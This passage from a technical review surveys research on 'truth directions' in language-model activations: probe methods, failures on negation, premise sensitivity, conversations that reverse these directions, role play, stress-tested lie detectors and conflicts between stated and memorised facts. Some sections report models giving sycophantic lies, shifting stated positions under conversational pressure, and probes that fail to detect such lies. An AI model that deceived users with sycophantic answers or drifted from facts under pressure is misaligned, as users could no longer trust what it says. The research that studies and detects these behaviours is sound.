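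The method used to find a truth direction made a large difference to steering. Marks and Tegmark derived directions from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then added them to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 while it judged translations of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, though the two classified the translations about equally well. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 despite being a poor guide to truth in general, so a large effect on the model's verdicts doesn't establish that a direction represents truth.

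*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts, and did the same for "No", to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. They then trained a probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising the average over all pairs of

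[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the other term penalises outputs near 0.5. That term is 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5, but 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no). The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

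CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy on ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. CCS therefore seemed able to detect what a model knew even when its output was wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later suggested that much of CCS's accuracy came from the contrasting pairs and that the consistency requirement may matter little.

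### Failure on negated sentences

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both kinds of probe on sentences containing "not". At three late layers of LLaMA 30B, labelled probes trained on affirmative statements were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60 per cent.

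One likely reason is that the probes had learned which words go together. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2 assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that responds to the association between Paris and France will therefore classify affirmative sentences correctly and negated ones incorrectly.

CCS probes failed in a different way. They met the consistency requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect negation. CCS subtracts each group's average activation, which should make negation hard for a linear probe to detect, because both groups then have the same average score before the logistic function. But the probe behind these figures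 had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it could use other differences between the groups, such as their spread. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried other settings, but accuracy did not improve.

They also raised an objection that better training would not remove. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1, so consistency under negation cannot single out truth. This leaves open how useful coherence is as a general criterion of belief.

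Later work has reduced the practical problem. Marks and Tegmark got better results by training on statements together with their negations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) identified one direction that works for both statements and their negations, and another that reverses under negation. It reported 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction.

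Whether a truth probe works on negated sentences also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative sentences in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10 the probes ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated after that. The choice of layer alone cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed the last layers of their model. Their study also used an older model and more varied, sometimes ambiguous statements.

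A truth direction that handles "not" may still work for only one kind of prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that when "Is the following correct?" came before a simple fact, the best truth direction was almost perpendicular to the best one for the fact alone, although the question provides no evidence about the fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred to the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

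### Does the score respond to a premise?

These experiments mostly test whether a score matches the facts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, instead varied the premise given before a statement and measured how the statement's score changed. In the terms used so far, the premise is a stated belief, and the altered premises are counterfactual inputs.

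The prompts come from two datasets. In the first, the prompt labels a description of a picture as correct ("Four children are playing in some water") and then presents a hypothesis ("The children are wet"). The model never sees the picture. The second dataset uses school science questions, where premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" support one answer and count against another. The model may already have learned these premises in training.

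Let p be the score of the hypothesis alone and p₊ its score after the premise. The *premise effect* is

PE = p₊ − p.

It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. The team measured five kinds of error:

| Error | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| SV | A shift in the wrong direction | size of PE if its sign is wrong, otherwise 0 |
| E1 | The effect of a corrupted premise, with random letters in place of its words | \|p(corrupted) − p\| / \|PE\| |
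| E2 | The effect of an unrelated premise | \|p(unrelated) − p\| / \|PE\| |
| E3 | Failure to take a negated premise at its word | (p₋ − p) / PE, or 0 if this is negative |
| E4 | Failure to ignore the negation | \|p₋ − p₊\| / \|PE\| |

Here p₋ is the score after a negated premise, one the text calls "incorrect". Dividing by the premise effect lets the researchers compare probes that respond strongly with those that respond weakly.

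E3 and E4 reflect opposite expectations. A model might treat what the text asserts as true. If the text says that a supporting premise is false, the hypothesis should then lose its support, and its score should return to p or fall below it. Or the model might rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. If it assigns a high probability to New York being in the northern hemisphere, it should use that estimate whether the text affirms or denies the premise, so p₋ should equal p₊. A model can meet both expectations only if the premise has no effect.

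Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone, 0.80 after a supporting premise, 0.56 after an unrelated one and 0.65 after the negated one. The premise effect is 0.30, in the right direction, so SV is zero. The unrelated premise moved the score by 0.06, which gives an E2 of 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. The negated premise left the score 0.15 above where it started and 0.15 below where the affirmed premise put it, so E3 and E4 are both 0.5. Other values of p₋ would give:

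| Score after the negated premise | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong on either view: denying the support strengthened the hypothesis |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | The negation made no difference |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Halfway between |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | The hypothesis lost its support |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1.33 | The denial counted against the hypothesis |

### What the probes showed

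Schouten and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with affirmed premises. The table shows results for the difference-of-means method at the layer where it was most accurate. The two score columns give averages for supported hypotheses, which scored about 0.50 without premises.

| Model and data | Premises in training | Layer | After premise | After negated premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
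|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | no | 19 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 7B, science | yes | 14 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| 7B, pictures | no | 14 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 7B, pictures | yes | 19 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 13B, science | no | 20 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| 13B, science | yes | 17 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
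| 13B, pictures | no | 14 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 13B, pictures | yes | 18 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

(The errors are trimmed averages over individual examples, so they cannot be worked out from the average scores.)

Premises moved the scores in the right direction on average, even for probes trained without premises. Scores for contradicted hypotheses fell in much the same way as scores for supported ones rose. In the 7B model, the team found no layer where a probe was better than chance but unaffected by premises. So there is no sign that the model evaluates the hypothesis before it takes the context into account.

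The scores also changed when they should not have. An E1 of about 1 means random letters shifted the hypothesis's score as much as the real premise did. Training the probes with premises reduced this error, but random letters still had 40 to 70 per cent of the real premise's effect. The larger model was not consistently better. Choosing a different layer sometimes reduced the errors only by lowering accuracy. For science questions in the 13B model, the probe trained without premises had its lowest overall errors at layer 9, where it was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent at layer 20.

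E2 is harder to interpret because the unrelated premises were not always irrelevant. For each picture, the team presented descriptions of other pictures as correct descriptions of that one. If a picture shows children standing outside a building, it probably doesn't show men eating in a restaurant, so a sensible reader would lower the score. One of the "unrelated" premises for a question about fog is that clouds and dust block visible light. Some of what E2 counts as error may therefore be coherent sensitivity, which makes the random letters a cleaner test.

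Negating the premises had a surprisingly smaller effect on pictures than on science questions, where the model could have its own view. On science questions, the model mostly followed the text. In the 7B model, calling the premises incorrect brought the score from 0.86 back to 0.52. On pictures, the score fell only to 0.79. Under the definitions of E3 and E4, this means the model relied on its own view of pictures it had never seen. A simpler explanation is that the word "incorrect" had little effect there. A probe that responded only to the subject matter shared by premise and hypothesis would also have an E4 of zero. A low E4 is therefore evidence of an independent view only if the researcher can show that the model has one.

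In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) made the later layers more responsive to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

### Moving the premise instead of rewriting it

So far the researchers had changed only the text, so the truth direction might only reflect the result of reasoning that happens elsewhere. To test whether the model *uses* a premise's position along the direction, Schouten's team changed that position directly. They ran the 13B model on science questions with affirmed premises and, in layers 8 to 14, shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards "false". Each shift was as long as the distance between the average true and average false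 statement. They then measured the hypothesis's score along the same direction.

Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. As in the drawer example, a vector that only favoured one answer would have raised both probabilities or lowered both, so the model must have combined the premise's altered position with how the premise relates to the hypothesis.

The edit changed scores most for supported hypotheses, by about ten percentage points. The premises had raised these scores by between 22 and 36 points in this model, so the edit removed only part of their influence. This is unsurprising because the premise remained in the prompt, where later layers could still use it. Directions from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the difference of means, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. The team measured the outcome with a probe, so the result shows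 how one internal score affects another, but not how the edit would affect what the model writes.

### How context turns and stretches the vector

A fixed probe can register a change of score but not a change in the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, a study from January 2026, tried to measure this change in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement they told the model to answer "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in another, and saved the activation just before the answer. They defined the truth vector v as the activation for the true answer minus the activation for the false one. After repeating this with a relevant passage in the prompt, they computed the angle between the two vectors and their relative size:

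angle = arccos[(v(context) · v(alone)) / (‖v(context)‖ ‖v(alone)‖)],

relative size = ‖v(context)‖² / ‖v(alone)‖².

(The text of the paper describes the relative size as a ratio of distances, without the squares.)

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and pointed in more similar directions in the middle layers. In the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle between them began falling around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, the angle stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle levelled off or rose again. In the final layer, the average relative size ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. Llama's vector grew significantly on seven of the eight datasets, while results for the other models were mixed.

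The team also compared relevant passages with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs and passages belonging to other statements. Relevant passages that contradicted what a model was supposed to have memorised turned its vector further than random passages did, by 13 to 22 degrees in Llama and 12 to 17 degrees in Mistral. Relevant passages that agreed with memory turned Llama's vector between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than random passages did. In the smaller models, the vector differed between relevant and random text mainly in size. On legal texts, random passages often turned the vector more than relevant ones.

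These measurements are less informative about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests, because the true and false labels don't affect them. Relabelling a true statement as false reverses both of its vectors, which leaves their sizes and the angle between them unchanged. The study therefore measures how context changes the difference between a model about to say "Yes" and one about to say "No", as instructed. That difference may involve truth, and separate probes did distinguish true from false answers, usually best in the middle layers. The angle between the vectors was only weakly related to changes in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

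The choice of sample may also matter, because the team kept only statements for which the model followed all four instructions. When the prompt contained contradicting passages, Llama followed the instructions 51 per cent of the time. If it tended not to follow the instructions when the passage and the required answer clashed, the study left out some of the cases where context had the strongest effect.

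A change of angle would still affect any probe trained on statements without context. If context rotates the truth direction by 60 degrees without changing its length, the probe detects only half the separation between true and false statements, because cos 60° = 0.5. This may partly explain why Schouten's probes responded more strongly to premises when their training data included premises. If the rotation exceeded 90 degrees, the probe would classify true statements as false, and some conversations do reverse a truth direction.

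## Opposite day and role play: truth directions that reverse

A conversation can reverse a truth direction for questions on one topic and leave it working for other questions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each one twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer word to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Because they supplied the answers, they could also score answers that the model would never give.

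They summarised each set of questions with a *margin*:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the regression's score, a⁺ is the right answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin. "Yes" and "No" are right equally often, so a direction that only detected the word "Yes" would have a margin near zero. A few large scores can outweigh the rest, so the margin can be negative even when some questions haven't reversed.

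### Opposite day

The first test used a three-exchange prompt. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In its scripted reply, the model declines because it is *not* opposite day, which on opposite day means it agrees. Two examples follow, in which the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

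The announcement weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the examples reversed it. On new science questions, false answers now lay further along the "factual" direction than true ones. A direction trained to separate ethical from unethical answers reversed too. The same reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

The original direction may have marked the answer the model was expected to give, which in ordinary prompts is nearly always the true one. Lampinen's team therefore refitted the direction on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to pick out the true answer in both cases.

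The refit does not rule out that the direction tracks what the current speaker believes rather than what is true. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, so such a direction would pass this test. It would misclassify a statement only when the speaker sincerely held a false belief about it.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The team next replayed two conversations to Gemma as though Gemma had written the model's side. In one, which Murray Shanahan and Beth Singler had published, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

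The refitted direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation. After the consciousness conversation, for example, claiming to have subjective experiences looked more "factual" than denying it. The results were similar in all layers from about layer 24 on, where the direction first became reliable.

A simple rotation of the truth direction could not produce this pattern, because it would also have reversed the general questions. The model's own answers changed just as selectively. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly:

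| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. The same conversation made the model worse at answering questions about what it is, perhaps because it had just called itself a god. The question sets seem small, since the percentages would fit as few as 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness.

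Contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth direction without labels, was no more robust. Lampinen's team ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified general questions well in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions.

### Changing speakers, scripts and stories

Gemma had not written either conversation, so the reversal does not depend on the model reaching its position by itself. The direction reversed in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies.

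They also used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the direction began to flip back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation by one exchange, in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions a long way back towards the correct answers, though it stayed negative. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, but the model still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly.

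Prompts in which the user asks for an openly fictional story and the model supplies one changed the scores much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect, and one about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model being tested, had somewhat more. The comparison involves only two stories, which differ from the conversations in content as well as framing. A closer control would present the chakras conversation itself as a transcript for the model to read.

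The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Size may explain this, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. The team could not test the conversations on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

### Did the model change its mind?

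One interpretation is that the conversation changed what the model believes. Both the activations and the answers changed, but only on the relevant topic, as they would if a belief had changed.

Experiments on longer contexts also find large changes in what models say. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety queries after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its positions on political questions after reading books and other long texts. The models' actions changed as well. In tasks where the choice of tool implied a position, GPT-5 switched positions in 40.6 per cent of cases after debating.

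But Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, and one of their controls makes it doubtful that the models were weighing evidence. They masked the sentences in the reading material closest in meaning to each survey question. If those sentences had persuaded the model, masking them should have reduced the shift, but it had no consistent effect, even with 200 sentences masked. The general slant of a text seems to matter more than what it says about the question, although their measure of similarity could have missed some relevant arguments. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long interactions, includes a separate test of whether models can tell new evidence from conversational pressure.

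The two-sided argument is harder to explain as a change of belief, because a model that had been persuaded should not reverse its view each time the speaker changes.

### Playing a part

Lampinen's team prefer to explain the reversals as role play. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a dialogue agent keeps playing whatever character the text so far suggests. (Shanahan also co-wrote the 2026 paper.) The opening prompt describes a character, and the conversation can extend or overwrite that description. On this view, beliefs belong to the characters and not literally to the agent.

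They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model can answer each question without having chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

The role-play reading explains why the direction flips with each speaker, why scripts from other models work, and why criticising earlier replies partly undoes the effect. It also explains why stories have a weak effect, since the model is playing an author who doesn't endorse the plot.

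Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of how context could select a role. Let c be a persona, c′ its absence and x the text so far. By Bayes' rule,

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

The first term on the right is how strongly the model favours the persona before reading the text, and the second is the evidence that the text provides. Moving the total from −5 to −3 raises the persona's probability only from 0.7 to about 5 per cent, but moving it from −1 to 1 raises it from 27 to 73 per cent. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly after a long period with little visible change. Bigelow's team gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit personas such as a psychopath. They then used their mathematical model to predict the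 network's behaviour at steering strengths it had not been fitted to, and the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual behaviour. The "belief" that changes here is about which persona the text calls for, and it need not involve any belief about chakras.

Yet a model can adopt a persona without its truth direction scoring the persona's false beliefs as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. The model always adopted the identity it was given. The paper then scored false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, against false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. For all 15 personas, prompting lowered the scores of the accepted falsehoods less than those of the rejected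 ones, but it did not move the accepted falsehoods into the range of true statements.

This counts against both a change of belief in those prompts and the idea that a truth direction always represents what the current role would assert. The difference from Gemma might come from the models, the probes or the length of the text. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because scoring them in the model's turn gave similar results. The difference might also arise because a prompt naming Darwin only specifies a role, whereas in the chakras conversation "the model" had already defended the claims for several turns.

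### Did the direction ever mean truth?

The third reading is that the regression found something that usually accompanies truth but did not in these conversations. The opposite day results show that this happened with the original direction, and it could also have happened with the refitted one.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confusions in probes from earlier work. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets against a wrong answer in the right ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes preferred the wrong answer, so they were apparently responding to whether the model had followed instructions.

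They also built a probe that avoids this confusion. In some of its training examples, they told the model to always answer "No", then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, but still labeled "Yes" as true. They tested the probe with 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther, and placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt. They measured how often a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in Lampinen's main experiments, the new probe averaged 0.900. One earlier probe scored 0.982 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but only 0.201 when true and false answers both followed the persona prompt.

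At least in short prompts, Gemma's activations contain a direction that mostly separates true from false, even when the role calls for the false answer. The new probe also ranked answers almost perfectly when the prompt said a character privately believed 7 × 6 to be 13, so it was not just tracking the character's beliefs. It was less reliable for a wizard from Harry Potter, scoring 0.693.

This makes it more likely that Lampinen's refitted direction mixed truth with what the current speaker would sincerely say. The training methods were similar, but von Klinski and colleagues read the activation at the end of the turn instead of at the answer word. In Llama 3.3 70B, this change of position raised an older probe's score under the persona prompts from 0.607 to 0.898. But they tested only single exchanges, so their probe might also reverse in a long conversation. Running it on the chakras conversation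 would be the most direct test.

### When the same edit has the opposite effect

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the causal role of the direction that reversed. They measured it after supplying the answer, when it could no longer affect which answer the model chose. For steering, they used a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether "Yes" was correct.

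Adding this direction in an empty prompt made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to chakra questions, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "No" more likely. For consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation, so an edit that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The chakras result also doesn't fit the simple sum in Bigelow's account, under which a steering vector should push in the same direction in any context. However, the vectors in that account represented personas, while this one represented an answer.

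Even a direction that separates truth from falsehood across many settings may have little influence on the output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that steering a model along such a direction slightly worsened its performance, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers.

Changes of this kind are also a problem for *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into a small number of features that researchers then try to name. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that these tools treat each position in a text as independent of the others. In real activations, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance at a position, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as the text went on. This gives researchers a reason to recheck a label found on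 short prompts before relying on it late in a conversation, although it does not show that any particular feature changes its meaning.

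## Stated facts against memorised facts

A long conversation changed Gemma's answers about chakras, but a single sentence can change a model's answer about a fact it learned in training. GPT-2 continues "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", it usually continues with "Google". Recalling a memorised fact is the closest a language model comes to a fixed computation, because the fact is stored in the weights, which the prompt cannot change. The false sentence may have altered the recall itself, or the model may still have recalled "Apple" before something else outweighed it.

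### Where recall happens

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where GPT-2 recalls facts. They added random noise to the vectors for the words naming a fact's subject, which stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers had a large effect, and the team concluded that these MLPs hold the facts. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues found that MLPs in early layers add related information at the subject's position, and attention in late layers selects the information needed to complete the sentence and writes it at the last position.

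The network therefore recalls "Apple" in two stages. It first adds information about the iPhone at the word "iPhone", and attention later brings "Apple" to the position where the model must answer. The question can influence this process. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) used questions about which continent a country is in, and reversed the part of the activations that specified the requested country. This changed both the answer and the information about continents that formed in later layers. A false statement about the answer might also interfere at either stage.

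### Two answers in one run

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tracked both answers through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the larger Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts like the one about the iPhone. The main tool was the *logit lens*, which takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. This gives "Apple" and "Google" a score at each layer and position.

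In GPT-2's early layers, the memorised answer scored highest at the subject's position, and the stated answer scored highest where it appeared in the prompt. At the final position, both scores rose across the layers from below 1 to about 15. The stated answer scored higher after the fifth layer and ended with the higher score on 96 per cent of prompts, compared with about 70 per cent in Pythia.

Attention heads produced most of the gap. Some copied "Google" to the final position. Two others, in GPT-2's last two layers, also attended mainly to "Google" but lowered its score, and they accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect against the stated answer. When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of memorised answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent.

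Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found that GPT-2's first choice was right on just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu's team had meant to keep only facts that the model knew. With properly filtered prompts, the same edit still raised the share of memorised answers from 5 to 46 per cent.

The finding about the subject's position held up less well. Over half the prompts concerned vehicles or computers, whose names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". For topics such as arts and entertainment, neither answer scored highly at the subject. Some of the apparent recall at the subject may have been the network detecting a word already in the prompt. The edit also had less effect in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, where boosting the corresponding heads raised the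 share of memorised answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) had earlier reported an attention head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B that promotes the memorised answer. Each prompt named a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. The prompts paired every country with every other country's capital. The model gave the stated city 26 per cent of the time and the memorised one 43 per cent. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 changed these figures to 86 and 4 per cent.

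A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect rather than just silencing it, so the head suppresses whatever it would have promoted. Since this edit worked so selectively against the memorised city, the head was probably still promoting that city after the model had read the false statement. However, the head mostly promotes words related to geography, and on a dataset with many kinds of fact the same edit reduced both stated and memorised answers, so it is not a general switch between memory and context.

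### Telling the model which source to use

These prompts don't include an instruction on whether to accept the false statement, so neither answer is clearly wrong. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added one in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. Each prompt had the statement "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to the context, and then a question asking for the capital of France. Only the stated goal differs between the two versions.

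The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, then patched the output of its attention layers at the final token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But "London" remained improbable at that token until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to encode which source to use rather than the answer itself. Layer 24 mattered for both answers, which suggests that it uses this choice to help retrieve the matching answer.

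They then looked for a single direction that sets the choice. Let h be the activation at the final token after layer 16, and u a vector of length 1. The edit replaces the part of h that lies along u with a fixed amount c:

h̃ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

They trained u so that swapping this part between runs would switch the answer. Then they removed the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 for context or −6 for memory. The model answered correctly under both settings for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent with the written instruction. The same u achieved 73 per cent in the original model, before the extra training, so the training did not create the direction from nothing. Similar directions worked in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

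The direction u passes the drawer example's test for a goal vector, because its effect depends on the facts in the prompt. The researchers trained it to produce these answers, so it could still work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. But versions of the model that did better with written instructions also had ordinary activations that separated the two instructions more clearly along u (a correlation of 0.91), which is evidence against this.

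Instructions have a large effect on more recent models too. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence about, for example, who directed a film. Told to use only this document, all five almost always gave its answer. Told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they behaved very differently. The published rates imply this division of 100 answers:

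| Model | Document's answer | Model's own answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

(The paper's headline figures, from 6 to 71 per cent for following the document, leave out the last column.)

With no instruction, Claude accepted the false sentence 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 85 per cent if it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and to 72 per cent for the best-known third of the facts. So how strongly a model has memorised a fact matters, but much less than the instructions in the prompt.

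An instruction can make models less likely to give memorised answers even when the prompt contains no competing answer. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) told six models to answer only from supplied facts but supplied none. Their F1 score was 0.035, compared with 0.299 when the prompt allowed them to use what they knew. They may still have recalled the answers internally without outputting them.

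### Does the statement change the recall?

Part of the recall cannot depend on the statement. Information only moves forwards through the text, so the MLPs' output at the first "iPhone" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name Google or Apple.

The second "iPhone" comes after the statement, so the statement could affect how the model processes it. Ortu and colleagues found that GPT-2's first MLP layer raised the memorised answer's average score from 0.38 to 0.74 at the first mention of the subject and from 0.9 to 1.93 at the second. The false statement evidently doesn't stop the boost. Testing whether it weakens the boost would require comparing the second mention after a false statement with the second mention after an irrelevant one, using subjects whose names don't contain the answer. Blocking attention to the statement would also help. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) blocks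 attention from the words that name an entity to the supplied context, up to a chosen layer, and tracks which answer the model then prefers. Combining this block with a measurement at the entity's own position would test the statement's effect on the boost fairly directly.

What happens at the final position is less clear. The scores for both answers rise, as they would if the two were competing, but the sentence calls for a company name, so a score of 15 for "Apple" is hard to interpret without an unrelated company's score for comparison. The edit to GPT-2's two heads is better evidence. Those heads lower the score for "Google" without raising the score for "Apple", so if strengthening them makes the model say "Apple", "Apple" must already have ranked second. This happened in about half the prompts. When Dotsinski's team tried the edit on prompts that ended in a question, about 1,400 of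 4,329 produced neither answer, so the memorised answer probably did not rank second in those cases.

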